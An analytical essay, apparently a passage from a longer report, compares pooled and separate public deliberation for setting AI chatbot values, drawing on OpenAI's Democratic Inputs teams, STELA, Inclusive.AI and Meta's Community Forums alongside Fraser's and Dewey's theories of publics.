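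Polis influenced the programme from the start. Moats and Ganguly cite a magazine report that traces the programme to conversations between OpenAI and the people behind Polis. In a transcript published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, also linked it to a long conversation with OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba about using generative AI to improve deliberation. The programme's call was for processes that could run online at large scale. It required experiments with at least 500 people and described a hypothetical system based on Polis, with a chatbot to help people clarify their positions.

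Moats and Ganguly read the call, the ten teams' reports and related publications. They also held five interviews and exchanged emails with two more respondents, which gave them contact with six of the teams. They did not count themes. They looked for what the texts took for granted, which often became visible only when one team did something different. They identified six assumptions that most of the teams shared:

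| Shared assumption | A project that took a different approach |
|---|---|
| Participation must be scalable | Deliberation at Scale held video discussions among three or four people |
| It concerns a single, general-purpose model | Ubuntu-AI designed an image generator with African artists |
| One form of participation suits everyone | Inclusive.AI compared several voting methods |
| The aim is to extract abstract principles | Case Law for AI Policy asked people to choose between responses to specific situations |
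| People should reach consensus on the principles | Recursive Public passed divisive questions on for further discussion |
| Participants should be representative of the population | Inclusive.AI recruited from two marginalised groups |

The approach in Case Law for AI Policy shows how much a statement of principle can leave open. In one case, a user wants to evict a guest who has overstayed. An AI system generated variations that changed details such as which state the apartment is in or how long the guest has stayed, and participants picked the best response to each. People who agree that a chatbot should be helpful and careful might well disagree about these cases.

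By all accounts, OpenAI was hands-off once it had funded the teams, although one team told Moats and Ganguly that the company preferred statements in the form of principles. Most teams still asked participants how AI systems should behave, not what problems or worries they had about AI. Moats and Ganguly think this is probably because of the call, together with the requirements of Polis and constitutional AI. OpenAI may also have selected teams whose proposals already matched its expectations. Under either explanation, the organiser's framing prevailed without anyone having to enforce it. The list of assumptions is still two researchers' interpretation, and other readers might have drawn up a different one.

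Moats and Ganguly found that they had brought their own assumptions to a small, informal focus group with teachers in Kolkata. The teachers asked ChatGPT to write multiple-choice quizzes. The researchers expected problems with cultural bias, so the moderator asked whether a sentence about a quick brown fox was too Western for the students. One teacher said it was not, because they tried to expose students to many kinds of scenario. The moderator then had ChatGPT adapt the question, and it produced a sentence about how people in Kolkata celebrate Durga Puja, a Hindu festival. The teachers laughed, but Moats and Ganguly could not tell whether the teachers found it charming or clumsy, and doubt that an AI system summarising the transcript would have noticed the ambiguity.

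When the moderator asked more openly what problems ChatGPT might cause, a teacher instead raised the concern that students might learn to predict what would be in a quiz if ChatGPT produced similar questions for teachers across the country. The researchers had not expected this, and they attributed their mistake to being cosmopolitan and having read a lot about fairness in machine learning.

One teacher's remark shows that organisers can misjudge what people care about even when they set out to avoid imposing a framing. It cannot show how often this happens, because it is a single remark from a group recruited through personal networks. The leading question about foxes did little harm, since the teacher disagreed with its premise. But the researchers learned from her disagreement only that their guess was wrong, and they needed an open question to find out what the problem was.

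The evidence that the *majority's* framing is the default is less direct. Fraser cites research showing that men interrupt women more than women interrupt men, take longer turns, and have their contributions ignored less often. According to *Democratic Theory and Political Science*, studies have also found gender and social biases in jury deliberations. Lupia and Norton (2017), in *Inequality is Always in the Room*, argue that problems of power remain even when the procedure appears to treat everyone equally. These findings suggest that high-status speakers have more influence over a discussion, but they do not show that those speakers determine what it is about. Nor do they explain how a majority would dominate a silent vote, where the likely reason is that larger groups write more of the statements.

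### What a scoring rule leaves out

A formula cannot score a view that nobody has expressed, so it matters whether people get the chance to express their views. Someone who ranks four prepared responses has little chance, unless the organisers also ask for comments. Participants on Polis have more, since they can add their own statements. In Collective Constitutional AI they submitted just over one each on average, so at that rate a community of 30 would have contributed about 34 statements.

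In Recursive Public, people used this freedom to go beyond the usual questions. Their responses to an open question included broadly supported proposals to pay people when developers use their data for training, limit AI's energy use, and take animals' interests into account. An illustrator who wanted to be paid could therefore have found allies in a single pooled process, as long as the organisers asked a broad enough question. But about half of the participants worked in or around AI, half lived in the UK, and roughly 65% were men, so this was not a group on the margins of the debate.

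People also went beyond the narrow question about local culture. A language model sorted the youth group's statements into three themes. One theme, with 12 statements, was about regulating AI and took no position on whether answers should vary between countries. In Taiwan, about 40 people met face to face to discuss the results of the online vote. They disagreed about whether AI systems should adapt to local norms, but most thought users should be able to switch between outputs, an option the question had not mentioned. Pooled processes can therefore pick up a new framing if they let people write statements or talk to each other.

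A new framing can still disappear later in the process. Moderators have to remove some statements, and Recursive Public's moderators removed those that were harmful, "unrelated or derailing". A statement that challenges the question can seem both unrelated and derailing. The team recorded every moderation decision, so it is at least possible to check for such removals. A new framing can also be lost in voting, because someone who thinks a statement addresses the wrong issue can only pass on it, and the group-aware consensus score counts a pass the same as a disagreement.

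Summaries can also bring the original framing back. According to the language model's summary, the youth group agreed most about universal principles, with substantial support for local adaptation as well. But in the model's tallies, 93% of the votes on the regulation theme were in favour, compared with 77% for universal principles. These tallies are unreliable, because a single statement had 207 votes against it, while the largest number the model gave for an entire theme was 104. The summary seems to answer mainly the question the organisers had asked. Its suggested next steps included regulation, though mainly as a way of balancing global and national rules.

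Training can narrow a framing further, even when participants helped to create it. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) discusses a project on images of public spaces. Over two years, participants came up with 634 concepts and consolidated them in workshops into six criteria, including safety, comfort and inclusivity. People then made 37,710 comparisons between images, and the training method used majority voting to turn their judgements on the criteria into a preference for one image over another. Many comparisons were neutral, but the preference data do not show whether a neutral answer means that two images are equally good, that they don't show enough to judge, or that people disagree about what safety is.

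Mushkani calls the general problem "ontological flattening". Developers turn a contested idea into a fixed category, treat it as neutral, and give those affected no effective way to challenge it. A system can collect varied opinions and still have this problem, because all the opinions are about the same category. The paper is mainly conceptual, and its three cases come from companion papers whose results Mushkani does not independently verify. Mushkani also accepts that every AI system has to simplify, and considers this acceptable if developers explain the simplification, keep a record of dissent and allow people to appeal.

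The last part of the premise concerns rules that reward consensus. OpenAI reports that every session of the collective dialogues on Remesh included a small group who felt strongly that restricting which questions an AI assistant can answer was wrong in all circumstances. Majority voting produced outcomes that they strongly opposed. Arguably, these participants had a different framing, since the organisers asked what a policy on medical advice should contain, while the group objected to having restrictions at all. Konya and colleagues' bridging score might not have helped them either, because it protects demographic groups, and people with this view may have been spread thinly across all of them.

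Fraser wrote in 1990 that, until quite recently, most people had thought of domestic violence as a private matter between a fairly small number of couples. Feminists were in the minority in considering it a public concern, and they changed the majority's view only after a long public argument. Before that argument, a statement calling domestic violence a matter for everyone would have lost a vote. It would also have failed under a rule requiring support from every opinion group, if the software had found a group who saw domestic violence as private.

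A defender of these rules could reply that developers should not train a model on principles most people reject, and that for every minority ahead of its time there are others who are simply wrong. This is a good reason not to adopt every minority view, but not a reason to leave such views out of the results. Andy Stirling, a scholar of science policy, made a related distinction in a 2008 article, *"Opening Up" and "Closing Down"*. An appraisal of a technology closes a decision down when it produces a single recommendation, and opens it up when it shows how the recommendation depends on people's starting assumptions and perspectives. Stirling argued that public participation can close decisions down just as expert analysis can, so involving the public is not enough to open them up.

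Recursive Public looked for both disagreement and consensus. Moats and Ganguly describe it as a response to the danger that too much emphasis on consensus hides the variety of opinions. OpenAI, however, lists it among the processes designed to find proposals with strong support across polarised groups. The project's own report identifies divisive subjects, such as geopolitics, and recommends discussing them further. But its map of ideas, which groups statements by meaning, includes only those with more than five votes where at least 75% of voters gave the same answer. This reduced the 389 statements to 250. The map therefore mostly shows what people agreed about, including proposals that most voters rejected.

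Generative social choice aggregates answers but still gives a large enough minority a statement of its own. The objection to consensus filters therefore holds for Polis scores and bridging scores, but not for every way of combining answers from a single public.

### Whether people who meet apart frame the question differently

Fraser's theory of counterpublics gives the main reason to expect that they do. She argues that if a society has only one public, members of subordinated groups have nowhere to discuss their needs without dominant groups supervising them. They are then less likely to find words for what they want, and less able to defend their interests in the wider debate. Her main example is late twentieth-century American feminism, which had its own journals, bookstores, research centres and conferences. There women invented terms such as "sexual harassment", "date rape" and "the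 double shift", which they then used to argue their case in public.

According to *Feminism, Capitalism, and Critique* (2017), the idea of several competing publics is now well established in writing on deliberative democracy. Fraser's history shows that a group can develop its own framing and eventually persuade others to adopt it. But successful movements are the easiest to remember, and her examples do not show how often groups that meet separately produce anything new.

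The feminist counterpublic also differed from a research workshop in that its members created it, chose its subjects and kept it going for years. In value elicitation, an organiser usually recruits the participants, writes the questions and summarises the answers. The teachers in Kolkata met as a group with shared work and local knowledge, but outsiders decided that they would discuss AI in teaching and test ChatGPT. Inclusive.AI recruited disabled people in the US and people from the Global South, but still asked them which values AI should follow. STELA also kept its communities apart, but separation alone does not make them counterpublics in Fraser's sense.

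Organisers' assumptions can enter a separate meeting even through the software they use. Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines that was one of the ten teams, held focus groups online and in person. According to OpenAI, Rappler's team had difficulty transcribing discussions in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon because the available speech recognition worked less well in those languages. An organiser who relies on such transcripts may miss the expressions that distinguish one group's account from another's.

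Participants also bring dominant framings with them. People in a marginalised community read much of the same news as everyone else and use the same products, so they may well describe AI in the terms that companies and journalists use. In *Beyond Preference Aggregation*, Zhang and Lu (2026) argue that historical and structural inequality shapes people's preferences before anyone collects them. This counts against treating pooled preferences as neutral, but it also weakens the case for separate groups, because meeting separately does not by itself remove these influences.

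Zhang and Lu also warn against treating communities as units with fixed preferences. A well-paid technology worker and a content moderator with insecure work may live in the same country but have very different experiences of AI. If an organiser puts them in one group to represent that country, the more confident of the two may define the problem for both, as in any other mixed discussion. Fraser acknowledges that some counterpublics are hostile to democracy and equality, and that even well-intentioned ones can marginalise some of their own members.

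Zhang and Lu's paper is purely theoretical, as are most of the arguments on both sides. Testing whether separation changes what people say requires experiments that compare separate groups with mixed ones.

### When separation adds something

If all four premises are true, they show that someone other than the organiser should be able to change the question. That does not necessarily require separate meetings, since there are several ways to arrange it in a single public. Organisers can start with an open agenda and use the results to choose narrower questions, as Recursive Public tried to do. Moats and Ganguly suggest asking people for problems, fears and experiences instead of principles, and letting them vote on which experiences resonate with them. Mushkani wants the people affected by a system to have the power to revise its categories, including after its release. Even Shen and colleagues,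 who draw on Fraser, suggest bringing people from very different backgrounds together in small online forums.

Meeting separately can help a group most when its members do not yet have words for their concern. The teacher in Kolkata could describe the problem of predictable quizzes as soon as someone asked an open question, and she could probably have typed it into a form. A woman who experienced sexual harassment before the term existed could also have described what had happened to her, but without talking to other women she might not have known that it was common, or that it was more than her own bad luck. An empty box for new statements does little for someone in her position. This is the strongest case for separate meetings, though it rests on Fraser's theory and historical examples rather than on any test with AI systems.

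It also requires more time than most value elicitation allows. People need to compare experiences, try out descriptions and reject some of them before anyone asks them for a rule. They may decide that the model's behaviour is not their main concern or, as Moats and Ganguly point out, that they do not need AI at all. An organiser who needs principles for a constitution has no way to include that answer.

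In Fraser's account, a counterpublic is both a place to withdraw and regroup and a base from which to persuade wider publics. She argues that even an equal society would need at least one arena where people from different groups could debate policies that affect them all. She distinguishes weak publics, which only form opinions, from strong ones, such as parliaments, which also make decisions. By that standard, all the publics in the Democratic Inputs programme were weak, whether organisers pooled them or kept them apart. OpenAI had said the experiments would not be binding, and many of the teams told Moats and Ganguly that the company did not seem very interested in the results.

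## Separate deliberations with distinct communities

Organisers of separate deliberations first have to decide which communities to involve. Some recruit people who share an identity, such as African Americans or disabled people. Others draw a sample from each of several countries and treat each country as a public. Organisers can also work with existing groups, such as churches or patients' associations, which have their own members, leaders and aims. The choice affects who gets to speak and what anyone can later claim on their behalf.

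### Samples and organised groups

The case for recruiting by identity starts from the concern that a project can produce a net benefit while leaving a minority worse off. Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Envisioning Communities*, object to judging AI projects by their net benefit for this reason. They compare the problem to the way a machine learning system that maximises its overall score favours the largest category in its data. They want the communities that an AI system will affect to define what counts as good, with particular attention to the most vulnerable. Recruiting from a marginalised group at least ensures that organisers hear from its members, whereas a random sample may include very few of them.

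In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han argue that research on AI and democracy relies too heavily on mini-publics, groups of randomly selected citizens who meet for a limited time to deliberate. In their view, people usually form their political opinions in families, congregations and other groups rather than alone, and they take part in politics because they are attached to a group or a cause. Members of a mini-public, by contrast, are strangers who are asked to reason together as if they had no stake in the outcome, and who go home when the deliberation ends.

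Farrell and Han base their alternative on Dewey, who started from the "objective fact that human acts have consequences upon others". Everyone who is affected by a problem and has a practical interest in dealing with it belongs to a potential public. They become an actual public when they recognise the problem and act together to resolve it. By this definition, neither a random sample nor a demographic category is a public. Latina/o/x Americans might be a potential public if chatbots insult them, but they would have to notice the problem and organise to become an actual one.

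The essay's main example is ISAIAH, a multi-faith coalition in Minnesota that helped pass a large package of social legislation in 2023, when the bills' supporters had a majority of one in the state senate. Its members include 46 Islamic centres and Muslim community organisations, white working-class people in rural areas, 500 child-care centres, churches and groups of young adults. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, the coalition's progressive Christians were furious, while its Muslim members, its Black barbershops and part of its rural base supported the ruling. Their leaders negotiated and stayed together. Doran Schrantz, then the executive director, credits years of practice at bargaining over their differences. The organisers met for four hours every other Monday, and representatives of each constituency met for three hours a month.

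This account comes from a former director and describes a coalition that held together. Farrell and Han acknowledge that most groups in American politics do not work like ISAIAH, and they point out that civic associations in Weimar Germany helped the Nazis rise.

Defenders of random selection reply that if organisers invite existing groups, those with the most money, staff and confidence will tend to dominate, and people who belong to no group will have no voice. A lottery gives a lobbyist no better chance of a seat than anyone else. Another of Farrell and Han's examples gives this worry some support. When Americans debated an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys, doctors and scientists dominated at first, and patients and donor families had to win a place in the discussion. It took a decade to reach a compromise that most of them could accept. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical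 Challenges of Generative AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, justifies deliberation on the grounds that the people a policy affects should be able to discuss it and understand the reasons for it. A lottery fits this reasoning too, because many of the people whom chatbots affect have no organisation to represent them.

The two sides partly want different things. A random sample can estimate how common a view is, while a standing organisation can contribute knowledge its members have built up over years and will still be there to complain if a developer ignores the result. Farrell and Han admit that they overstate the contrast, and they accept citizens' juries in a supporting role.

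Samiksha, a project to test health chatbots in India, involved both existing organisations and individual members of the public. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers interviewed five civil-society organisations that work on health about what people ask chatbots and what a good answer needs. They turned the interviews into instructions for 15 paid workers, who wrote test questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam and judged the answers of three language models. The organisations therefore helped decide what the test was about. Hamna and colleagues value the organisations' ability to "filter and frame" users' concerns, but that ability also gives the organisations power over what developers hear. Four of the five ran chatbots themselves, so they had interests as providers as well as knowledge of patients. The workers were not typical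 patients, since all were between 19 and 36 and used chatbots regularly, and 14 of the 15 had studied beyond high school.

### STELA: four communities in the United States

STELA is the best-documented attempt to derive rules for a chatbot from separate discussions. Bergman and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, held the discussions between December 2022 and March 2023 with 44 people in the US: 12 women, 9 Latina/o/x people, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians. They chose groups that had a history of marginalisation and were feasible to recruit. Within each group, they looked for people who differed in characteristics such as age, income and where they lived.

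To prepare material for discussion, the researchers asked experts on identity-based harms, including journalists, academics and civil rights lawyers, to list themes and examples of toxic speech about each group. One theme was the portrayal of Latina/o/x people as "illegals". The researchers then had a language model play both a user and a chatbot, with instructions to steer the chatbot into inappropriate remarks on each theme. They used phrases such as "subtly imply" and "well-meaning but" to get borderline cases. From hundreds of dialogues per theme, they picked 6 to 10 for each session, leaving out those that were plainly harmless or very toxic.

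In the second stage, each community had two 90-minute video discussions, with different participants in each. Beforehand, participants rated on a seven-point scale how appropriate the chatbot's responses were, and could explain their ratings. A professional moderator then took the group through the dialogues, asking people for their reasons and what they thought of others' comments. After discussing each dialogue, participants rated it again anonymously. The moderator did not ask them to reach a consensus.

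In the third stage, two of the researchers wrote the rules. They sorted their notes into comments on what was appropriate, comments on what was not, and suggestions for better responses. They then derived rules from the complaints and suggestions. For example, when a participant said a response "came off as judgmental and mean", the researchers wrote that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. They kept a rule even if only one of them had identified it. Finally, they merged similar rules from different sessions, which left 38.

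In the last stage, four experts in qualitative research and identity-based harms checked whether each group's rules were faithful to what its participants had said. The participants did not propose rules or approve the final wording. A separate review for conflicts with law, safety practice and human rights found some tensions, but Bergman and colleagues left the published rules unchanged because the purpose of this review was not to defer to the participants.

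### How STELA's rules differ from developers' rules

Bergman and colleagues compared the result with three sets of rules that developers had written: 57 for Anthropic's Claude, 23 for DeepMind's Sparrow and 11 for Meta's Llama 2. They sorted all the rules into ten categories. The table shows the percentage of each set that fell into each of seven categories. Some rules count in more than one category.

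| Category | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | STELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: avoid threats, harassment and stereotypes | 30.5 | 37.5 | 73.3 | 10.6 |
| Impartial: avoid bias and taking sides | 0 | 4.2 | 0 | 21.3 |
| Helpful: give useful information and context | 4.9 | 16.7 | 6.7 | 19.1 |
| Humble: avoid assumptions and allow for uncertainty | 4.9 | 4.2 | 0 | 12.8 |
| Factual: give correct information | 2.4 | 8.3 | 6.7 | 10.6 |
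| Honest: do not deceive or claim false abilities | 15.9 | 20.8 | 0 | 10.6 |
| Rights-respecting: uphold human rights | 11.0 | 0 | 13.3 | 0 |

The researchers take this as a sign that developers' rules reflect their own perspectives and needs. The choice of dialogues probably explains part of the difference. Llama 2's rules forbid content about weapons and self-harm, and Claude's mention risks to humanity's existence. STELA's participants had little reason to mention weapons or extinction because they were discussing remarks about their own communities, and the researchers had already removed the most toxic examples.

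The emphasis on impartiality is harder to dismiss, but it may not be specific to these communities. Bergman and colleagues conjecture that people whose experiences others have often played down especially want a chatbot not to do the same. However, the general sample of US adults in Collective Constitutional AI also put more weight on impartiality than Anthropic had. Americans of many backgrounds may want impartiality, in which case a pooled vote is enough to show it.

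The discussions gave reasons, which a vote could not have supplied. In one dialogue, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship, and the chatbot says that after five years in industry the user no longer counts as underprivileged. Participants in the Southeast Asian group objected that a wrong answer like this could put someone off higher education, and one wanted the chatbot to admit that it could not tell and refer the user elsewhere. In another dialogue, the chatbot attributes the shortage of African Americans in technology to unequal access to computers. A participant called the answer partly correct but said that it ignored how states provide worse services to Black schools. Developers also tell chatbots to be accurate and not to give unqualified advice. The discussions show what those rules would have to cover, and these details could go into the guidelines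 for people who rate a model's responses.

All four communities wanted accurate information with sources, and none wanted the chatbot to stereotype people, express personal opinions or make assumptions about the user. The differences between them are less certain. For example, the women's groups emphasised consideration for people of different identities and bodies, but four of their rules fall in this category, compared with three each for the African American and Southeast Asian groups. These numbers are so small that one extra remark could change the order.

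The communities also discussed different dialogues. Only Latina/o/x participants asked that the chatbot avoid the term "illegal aliens", but an expert had already named the portrayal of Latina/o/x people as illegal immigrants as a theme for their sessions. They may well have cared about the term anyway, but it is impossible to tell how much of the difference between the groups came from the dialogues they read rather than from the participants themselves.

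The researchers, not the participants, chose toxic speech as the problem to discuss. In the first session with each community, however, the moderator asked what themes were missing, and the researchers used the answers to prepare dialogues for the second session. Participants could therefore add an insult that the experts had overlooked, but it would have been much harder for them to move the discussion to another subject, such as whether an employer should use a chatbot to screen job applicants.

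Although the communities met separately, Bergman and colleagues drew a single set of rules from them. Three groups had each objected to a chatbot that makes assumptions, and the researchers merged these objections into a general rule against assuming the user's identity, preferences or intentions. The wording no longer shows who asked for the rule or what worried them. The researchers had not trained a model on the rules, and they leave open whether community rules reduce harm better than developers' rules.

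### Inclusive.AI: disabled people and the Global South

The Inclusive.AI team, one of ten teams that OpenAI funded, tested its process with disabled people in the US and with people from the Global South. According to Moats and Ganguly, a chatbot moderated group discussions about which values AI should follow, and participants then voted on which to prioritize. The team compared ranked voting with quadratic voting, where each person receives a budget of credits and casting $n$ votes on an option uses $n^2$ credits.

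Quadratic voting lets people show how much they care. With 100 credits, someone can cast 10 votes on a single option or 5 votes on each of four. Suppose 30 people out of 100 care most about one proposal and each cast 10 votes for it, for a total of 300. If the other 70 mildly oppose it and each cast 4 votes against it, their total is only 280, and the proposal passes. The method helps a very small community much less. Three people out of 100 can cast at most 30 votes for their proposal, and the other 97 can defeat it by spending one credit each.

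The trials found no significant difference in satisfaction with the voting methods between disabled people and people from the Global South. Satisfaction did vary with whether participants had trusted AI beforehand. Because this result concerns only the procedure, it does not show that the two communities wanted the same things from AI. It does suggest that the identity by which organisers recruit people may not be their most important difference. Moats and Ganguly also ask how a process run by a chatbot can include people who distrust chatbots, and suggest that such people may need a human moderator.

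*Aligning AI with Public Values* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2025), a later study using the same platform, compared expert and public views of how a model should interpret political videos. The 10 journalists interviewed emphasised emotion and narrative, while the 114 members of the public who deliberated on the platform prioritised clear facts, objectivity and emotional neutrality. The researchers also varied the voting method and the distribution of voting power, and report that the method significantly affected the results. The study's 2024 preprint adds that participants found their contributions especially meaningful under quadratic voting with equal power, and says that this arrangement helps minority voices. Participants' satisfaction with a vote is only indirect evidence for that, because people in a minority can feel heard and still be outvoted.

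### Community Forums in four countries

Meta's Community Forums are much larger and treat each country as a public. Meta says in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) that it held its forum on generative AI to complement advice from experts and others as it develops its policies. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab designed the forum, which took place over a weekend in October 2023.

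*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,545 participants: 336 in Brazil, 402 in Germany, 414 in Spain and 393 in the US. Meta chose the four countries, where its products have many users. The polling company YouGov recruited a separate sample in each country, and participants talked only to others from their own country, in their own language. Chang and colleagues therefore describe the forum as four independent deliberations.

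The method, Deliberative Polling, measures opinions before and after discussion. Participants completed a survey and received briefing material with arguments for and against each of 38 proposals. They then discussed the proposals in small video groups. Software, rather than a human moderator, managed the queue of speakers, prompted people who had not spoken, intervened when someone was uncivil and moved the group through the agenda. Each group helped choose questions for panels of experts with competing views. At the end, participants answered the survey again. The table gives the percentage in favour of six proposals before and after the event.

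| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should be humanlike | 47.5 → 48.2 | 41.9 → 39.6 | 37.7 → 53.7 | 39.4 → 43.4 |
| Chatbots should use past conversations even if the user is not informed | 41.6 → 30.2 | 33.7 → 24.7 | 44.9 → 37.9 | 43.7 → 34.0 |
| Chatbots should use data such as the user's online activity to personalise interactions | 69.6 → 65.0 | 32.6 → 32.1 | 56.5 → 58.5 | 46.6 → 43.4 |
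| The same, with the user's permission | 83.9 → 83.2 | 58.6 → 58.4 | 71.6 → 79.6 | 67.7 → 70.6 |
| Users may interact with chatbots in any way they desire within the law | 65.3 → 63.7 | 50.1 → 47.3 | 50.2 → 47.5 | 46.3 → 41.8 |
| Chatbots should offer friendly companionship only, not romance | 72.5 → 78.2 | 77.7 → 77.8 | 69.5 → 76.6 | 67.6 → 72.8 |

Opinion moved in the same direction in all four countries on some questions. Support for using past conversations without informing the user fell by 7 to 11 points in each country, and about three-quarters of participants in each ended up wanting chatbots to offer friendly companionship only. Fewer participants, between 43% and 51%, opposed letting informed users use chatbots in any way they like, including for romance. The countries remained far apart on personalisation, with Brazilians about twice as likely as Germans to support letting a chatbot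 use people's online activity. The Spanish became much more favourable to humanlike chatbots, while German support fell slightly. Pooling all the participants would have hidden these differences. For example, the four countries' figures on personalisation after the event average about 50%, which does not reflect opinion in either Brazil or Germany.

In the US, support for restricting an entertaining chatbot to its own role rose by 15.6 points, while the share who did not know fell by 10.6 points and the share opposed fell by only 2.7. Much of the increase probably came from people who previously had no opinion, rather than from people who switched sides. In Spain, more of the shift on humanlike chatbots came from people changing their existing views, since the share against fell from 41.1% to 33.2%.

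The figures in the table compare participants' answers before and after deliberation. They do not subtract changes among the 1,108 people in a control group, who took both surveys without deliberating. With 38 proposals in four countries, seven or eight changes would look statistically significant at the 5% threshold by chance even if no opinions had moved. The larger changes and those shared by all four countries are therefore more trustworthy than the many small ones.

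Chang and colleagues probably go too far in calling the participants highly representative and saying that the results apply to each country's population. YouGov interviewed more than 16,000 people from its online panels. About a third expressed interest, and 39% of those YouGov then invited took part. Weighting corrected the sample for age, gender and education, but not for interest in AI. About 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, whereas Huang and colleagues cite a survey from seven months earlier in which 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, whether or not they had used it. Non-users were generally more cautious about the proposals, so a forum with too many users would make the public look more permissive than it is.

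### The same questions in every country

All four countries received the same proposals and briefing material so, translation aside, the gap between Brazil and Germany on personalisation can't come from different questions. STELA lacks this advantage. An organiser who wants to compare communities has good reason to give them identical material. An advisory committee vetted the forum's material.

The drawback is that no country could define the problem for itself. The proposals covered matters such as which sources a chatbot should use and how humanlike or offensive it may be, but not who should profit from people's data. Participants could raise a new concern with the experts, but the final survey had no proposal on which to record it. If Brazilians and Germans had started from open questions, they might have chosen agendas that were hard to compare, but that would itself have been a finding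 about how the two publics differ.

The wording of a proposal is also part of the framing. Using the same wording in each country makes the comparison between them fair, but it doesn't make the wording neutral. Under the proposal on past conversations, a chatbot would use them "to offer the best user experience", a phrase that includes a benefit but no risk. Adding a requirement for the user's permission raised German support for personalisation from 32% to 58%, as the table shows. A company that wants to personalise its product could truthfully quote the higher figure, and a privacy campaigner could quote the lower one.

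Briefing material can also influence people's general attitude. In all four countries, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose after the event, from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain. More participants in every country could also say what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate. What they learned may explain their more positive view, but so could spending a weekend discussing how to improve chatbots at the invitation of a company that makes them.

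### Later forums on AI agents

Meta's next forum, in October 2024, moved from chatbots to AI agents, which carry out actions for a user. According to Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab (2025), participants discussed how agents should provide proactive, personalised experiences and how agents and users should interact. A copy of Meta's *community forums* page lists 887 participants from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The forum extended Meta's deliberations on generative AI well beyond Europe and the Americas, but its first question assumed that agents should be proactive and personalised.

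Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* describes a national Deliberative Poll. Before discussion, people were most excited about using AI to find information and least excited about using it for social interaction. The poll began with 1,068 survey respondents, of whom 570 entered the deliberating or control groups, and 271 completed the survey after deliberation. As in the 2023 forum, the final opinions came from a minority of the people the organisers originally contacted.

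According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta in sponsoring a November 2025 forum in which 503 people in India and the US took part. Outside organisations, including the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing material for balance and accuracy.

Stanford's announcement, *People Shaping AI*, reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to those if the agent protected their privacy or asked for approval before acting. They also supported agents that adapt to a user's culture, but wanted them to ask about the user's norms instead of guessing. STELA's participants had made a similar demand, which is some evidence that it is widely shared. The announcement reports these conclusions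 for both countries together, so it does not show where Indians and Americans disagreed. Separate samples make it possible to report such differences, but readers learn about them only if the organisers publish the results by country.

### Can a few people speak for a community?

Anyone who recruits by identity assumes that the identity matters to the question. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that the four groups in STELA are "large and multifaceted". A Southeast Asian woman could have joined either of two groups, and might have raised different concerns in each. In the study by Ali and colleagues, members of the same demographic group agreed only moderately about which responses were toxic. People in the same country also disagree. After the 2023 forum, support for humanlike chatbots differed by 14 points between Spain and Germany, but in every country at least a third of participants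 were on each side.

Dividing the groups further would soon require an unmanageable number of sessions. Two genders, four ethnic groups and three age bands make 24 combinations, which would need 48 sessions at STELA's rate of two each. The people in each group would still differ in religion, politics and much else. Dewey's definition suggests choosing a public by the problem its members share instead. People who use a health chatbot in Kannada, or teachers who write quizzes with ChatGPT, have a common reason to care about how that system behaves, whatever their background. They would still disagree, but about something they all know.

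Small samples are a separate problem. If 10% of a community holds a view, a group of 12 has about a 28% chance ($0.9^{12}$) of including nobody who holds it, even if organisers recruit at random. For a group of 9, the chance is 39%. A small group can also suggest a consensus where none exists. If a community is evenly divided on a question, a random group of 12 will still split by 9 to 3 or more about 15% of the time. A few confident speakers can add to this risk by influencing what the others say.

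Bergman and colleagues reply that they were looking for detailed reasons, not percentages that other researchers could replicate. That is a fair defence of focus groups, since one person's account of how a chatbot's answer could discourage a student is useful even if nobody knows how many others would say the same. The account supports the claim that some Southeast Asian Americans have this concern, but not that Southeast Asian Americans in general want a particular rule. STELA's method makes the two claims easy to confuse, because the researchers could turn one participant's comment into a rule that does not show how many people in the group agreed. An organiser could avoid this by putting the rules to a larger sample of the same community before giving them to developers.

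A larger sample would measure opinion better, but it would not give anyone authority to speak for the rest. Moats and Ganguly distinguish statistical representation, in which a sample resembles a population, from political representation, in which a group that developers have neglected gains a presence. Inclusive.AI offered only political representation. The paper also suggests that communities could choose their own representatives, who would have a stake in the outcome. Members can question such a representative about what she agreed to and replace her if they are dissatisfied. They can't do that with 12 anonymous people found by a recruitment company, or with a random sample of 400. This accountability is the strongest reason to involve organised groups, but it exists only where members really can replace their leaders, and it doesn't help people whom no group represents.

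## What mixed and separate discussion do to people's views

The argument for separate meetings assumes that people develop different views when they talk among themselves. Psychologists and political scientists have tested versions of this assumption by varying who is in a discussion group and recording how opinions, knowledge and speaking time change. Their experiments mostly concern political questions rather than AI.

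### Why like-minded groups become more extreme

Enclave deliberation is discussion among people who already think alike. Its best-known danger is group polarisation, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described in a working paper, *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999). After a discussion, group members tend to hold a more extreme version of the view they already leaned towards. Opponents of the minimum wage, for example, are likely to oppose it more strongly after talking to each other. The term can mislead, because the members of a polarising group all move in the same direction. A society splits when groups with opposite leanings each polarise.

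Part of the explanation is which arguments people hear. Suppose there are ten good arguments on each side of a question, and each person in a like-minded group of eight knows three for their own side and one for the other. If each person's arguments are a random selection and everyone shares all they know, each will hear on average 9.4 arguments for their own side and 5.7 for the other. Their own side's lead grows from two arguments to almost four. In a group with four people from each side, everyone would hear about 8.4 arguments for each. Briefing material that set out all twenty arguments would remove this difference between the two groups.

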